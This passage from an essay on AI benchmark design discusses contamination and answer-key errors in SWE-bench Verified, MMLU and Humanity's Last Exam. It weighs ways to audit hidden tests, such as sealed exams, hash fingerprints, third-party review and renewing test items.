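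The Claude example is the weakest. The comment Claude quoted was in the code that the fix removed, so the model could have learned it from any earlier copy of the software. The Gemini example is stronger because the prompt gave no details of the bug. But OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered, so the examples show that contamination existed but not how much it raised scores.

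Because the tasks are public, other researchers could follow up. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) included the same three tasks in an experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. *BenchChecker* (2026) estimated the effect of contamination on scores by excluding cases it judged contaminated. The top ten entries' scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by up to 11.8 percent, and their scores on tasks that take a person one to four hours fell by more than 20 percent.

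Publishing the tasks exposed their faults, but the solutions were already public because the projects had published their bug fixes before anyone made the benchmark. If OpenAI had kept its selection of 500 tasks secret, outsiders could not have audited them, and models could still have learned the fixes from the projects' code. Secrecy protects test items from contamination only if they are not already public in another form.

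### Errors in MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49 percent of the whole benchmark was faulty. The rate varied widely between subjects. In virology it was 57 percent, and about a third of the questions had the wrong answer marked as correct. Some faults came from copying questions out of their original sources. In chemistry, for example, part of a question had sometimes become answer A, and the original answer D was lost.

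Removing the faulty virology questions moved Llama 3.1 405B from eighth among ten leading models to joint first. But only 43 sound questions remained, and one question separated first place from fifth, so the new ranking isn't reliable either. In law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that these models may have memorised the wrong answers.

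The error rate is higher on Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, found that about 29 percent of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading. The exam's makers, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), then did their own check and in *Humanity's Last Exam* put the rate at 18 percent for a similar group of questions, or 25 percent with a counting method closer to FutureHouse's.

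In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 public questions. They accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. The revisions fixed unclear wording and faulty explanations as well as wrong answers, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

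Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, whose Qwen team develops models that are tested on the exam. They also used AI models to help find and correct errors, which could have moved some answers towards those that models tend to produce. Human experts made the final decisions, and others can check the revised questions because they are public.

The way the exam's makers chose questions probably raised the error rate. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the exam's paper by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors, describes more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that leading models could not answer. About 13,000 questions passed this filter and went to human reviewers. A question with a wrong answer key passes easily, because a model that answers it correctly appears to fail. If 5 percent of 70,000 separate questions had wrong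 keys and all of those passed, they would make up 27 percent of the 13,000. The reviewers would have had to catch thousands of errors. The Decoder reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and weren't required to fully check its accuracy.

### Finding errors without publishing the items

The exam's private questions may have a similar error rate, since they went through the same process, but outsiders can't check them. Errors can last a long time in a mostly hidden test. After announcing FrontierMath, Epoch AI took 19 months to correct many of the test's errors.

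The owner of a hidden test can look for suspicious questions by comparing models' answers. If several strong models confidently give the same answer and the answer key disagrees, the key may be wrong. Zhai and colleagues found a strong association between models' confidence and errors in the question or answer. According to Truong and colleagues, the College Board also monitors how SAT questions perform each time it uses them. But outsiders have to trust the owner to do this work and act on the results.

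The owner of a hidden test could let outsiders help check it by publishing which models solved each item, with a code number in place of the item's text. OpenAI needed only o3's results, not the wording of the tasks, to choose the 138 tasks for review. Publishing these results risks feedback leakage, because a developer that has logged the prompts may be able to match them to the code numbers. If the questions are yes/no, a single set of item-level results would then reveal the whole answer key.

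### Private content with public design

Truong and colleagues want evaluators to publish a test's design but hide its content, and to keep replacing or adding items. Their main example is the SAT, for which the College Board publishes studies of how well scores predict university grades.

A public design can help readers spot risks. SWE-bench's design shows that its tasks come from public code, so readers could have expected contamination. Readers who knew how briefly reviewers checked Humanity's Last Exam could have expected errors. But a good description of the checks can also be falsely reassuring. Engineers looking for faulty tests completed about 5,100 individual reviews to produce SWE-bench Verified, and at least 82 faulty tasks still got through. Most of those faults were in the software tests, which this proposal would have kept private.

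Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, test models on grammar and translation in 30 languages. They describe their methods in detail and publish examples that are not in the live test, but keep the test items private. In the grammar task, models decide whether a sentence contains an error. The best model's answers had a correlation of only 0.36 with the linguists' labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

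Burkert and colleagues chose sentences because leading models found them hard, so mislabelled sentences were more likely to get into the test, as in Humanity's Last Exam. The linguists checked one another's work, which reduces this risk. Outsiders still can't tell how much of the low score comes from models' poor grammar and how much from wrong or disputable labels.

### A sealed exam and the release of old items

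Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose keeping a test secret only until it is over. Researchers would submit tasks to a committee, and those who did could not enter models in the same round. The committee would publish rules such as the input format and time limits in advance, but not the kinds of task. Developers would commit to a fixed version of their model, and the organisers would test every entry with the same software. They would then publish the tasks, grading code and results.

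This arrangement would have let outsiders find SWE-bench Verified's faulty tests soon after the first results. If organisers found a grading fault during the exam, they would disclose it, correct it and rerun every model. Corrections may be harder after the exam, because a developer may have withdrawn the model that took part, but organisers who saved the responses could regrade them without rerunning the model. To prevent contamination, the tasks would also have to be new, because keeping old bug fixes secret would not help if models had already trained on them.

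Commercial models are harder to include. If a model runs on its developer's servers, organisers can ask the developer to keep the version fixed but can't verify that it does. Cruz and Aji would therefore report these results separately from those of models that organisers run themselves. They acknowledge that a small exam may cover too few abilities and that nobody has yet tried the full procedure.

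An evaluator that needs the same test for several years could instead release old items in batches. If it drew 100 items at random from a test of 1,000 and auditors found faults in 10, the estimated error rate for the whole test would be about 10 percent, give or take 6 points. The estimate would be misleading if the evaluator released only its best items, or only those it had dropped because of faults. Developers could also use the released items to train models for the task. M-GATE's published examples show readers what kind of item the test contains, but they can't support an error estimate because they are illustrations, not a random sample of live items.

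### Fingerprints of hidden items

Cruz and Aji also want organisers to publish a fingerprint of the sealed tasks in advance. The procedure has three steps:

1. The organisers put the items, answer key and grading code into an encrypted file and compute its hash, as a secure enclave does for its software.
2. They publish the hash before testing any models. Nobody can work out the items from it.
3. After the exam, they release the file and its decryption key. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the published one.

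A matching hash shows that nobody changed the file after the organisers published the hash. This would catch an evaluator who saw the scores and then swapped items to help a favoured company. It wouldn't reveal whether the evaluator had originally chosen items that favoured the company, or had shown them to a developer in advance. SWE-bench Verified's faulty tasks would have passed the check, because the faults were there from the beginning. If the evaluator never releases the file, the public has nothing to compare with the hash.

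Fingerprints could make releases of old items more trustworthy. An evaluator could publish a separate fingerprint for each of 1,000 items, adding random characters to each item first so that nobody could test guesses about its wording. A public lottery could then choose 50 items for release, and the fingerprints would prove that the evaluator had released the right ones. If 16 percent of the items were faulty, the chance that the lottery missed all of them would be less than one in 5,000, although auditors would still have to recognise the faults in the items released.

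### Review by a trusted third party

A hidden test can stay hidden if its owner shows it only to independent reviewers. They could check the items and grader, compare the test with its published design, and report an error rate. But readers would have to trust the reviewers' judgement, as they do when auditors can't publish their evidence.

A good review takes a lot of work. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified assigned at least six engineers to each of 138 tasks, which took at least 828 reviews. A trusted body that repeated the lighter 2024 review could have approved the same faulty tests. Competent reviewers can also disagree, as they did over Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse found 29 percent of answers wrong or misleading, and the exam's makers found fewer. Other experts could read the questions and judge for themselves, but if the test had been hidden, readers would have had to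 choose which reviewer to believe.

AI models could make these reviews cheaper and reduce the number of people who see the items. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes an AI agent that audited 168 benchmarks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) used another agent to compare instructions with tests in the public part of SWE-bench Pro. A hidden test's owner could run such an agent on the test inside its own systems. Outsiders would still need evidence that the agent works, such as results showing that it finds known faults in public tests.

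### Renewing items instead of hiding them

Supporters of full openness want evaluators to publish everything and deal with contamination by adding new items. Truong and colleagues, who prefer private content, report the supporters' argument that any hidden part can conceal bias and favour people with privileged access. Past audits support the case for openness. Academics checked MMLU, a startup checked Humanity's Last Exam, and a rival of the leading American developers then revised the whole exam, all without needing the owner's permission. Bansal and Maini, who also discuss the contamination of public tests, agree that openness lets researchers reproduce and improve them.

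New items can also be accurate. *VeRA* (2026) describes programs that generate new versions of mathematics problems together with their answers. Experts checked 220 such items and found no errors, which suggests an error rate below about 2 percent. Making problems harder was less reliable, as about a quarter of 2,299 harder versions failed the first check, though most of those were repairable.

Another approach is to collect questions from sources that keep producing new ones. *JFinBench* (2026) draws on the latest Japanese financial certification exams. Its human reviewers caught mistakes similar to MMLU's, such as conditions from a question being listed as answer options, so each new batch needs checking.

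Expert questions are also expensive. The prizes for Humanity's Last Exam came to $500,000, or $200 for each public question, before the cost of review. Evaluators must run older models again unless the batches of questions are equally hard. Some questions are unsafe or unlawful to publish at any time, such as those that would help someone make a weapon or that contain patients' records.

For most other items, the choice between openness and secrecy is mainly about when to publish. An evaluator can publish a question and still use it to test models that finished training before the question existed, as long as those models can't look up the answer. To test later models, the evaluator needs new questions that stay private until those models have finished training.
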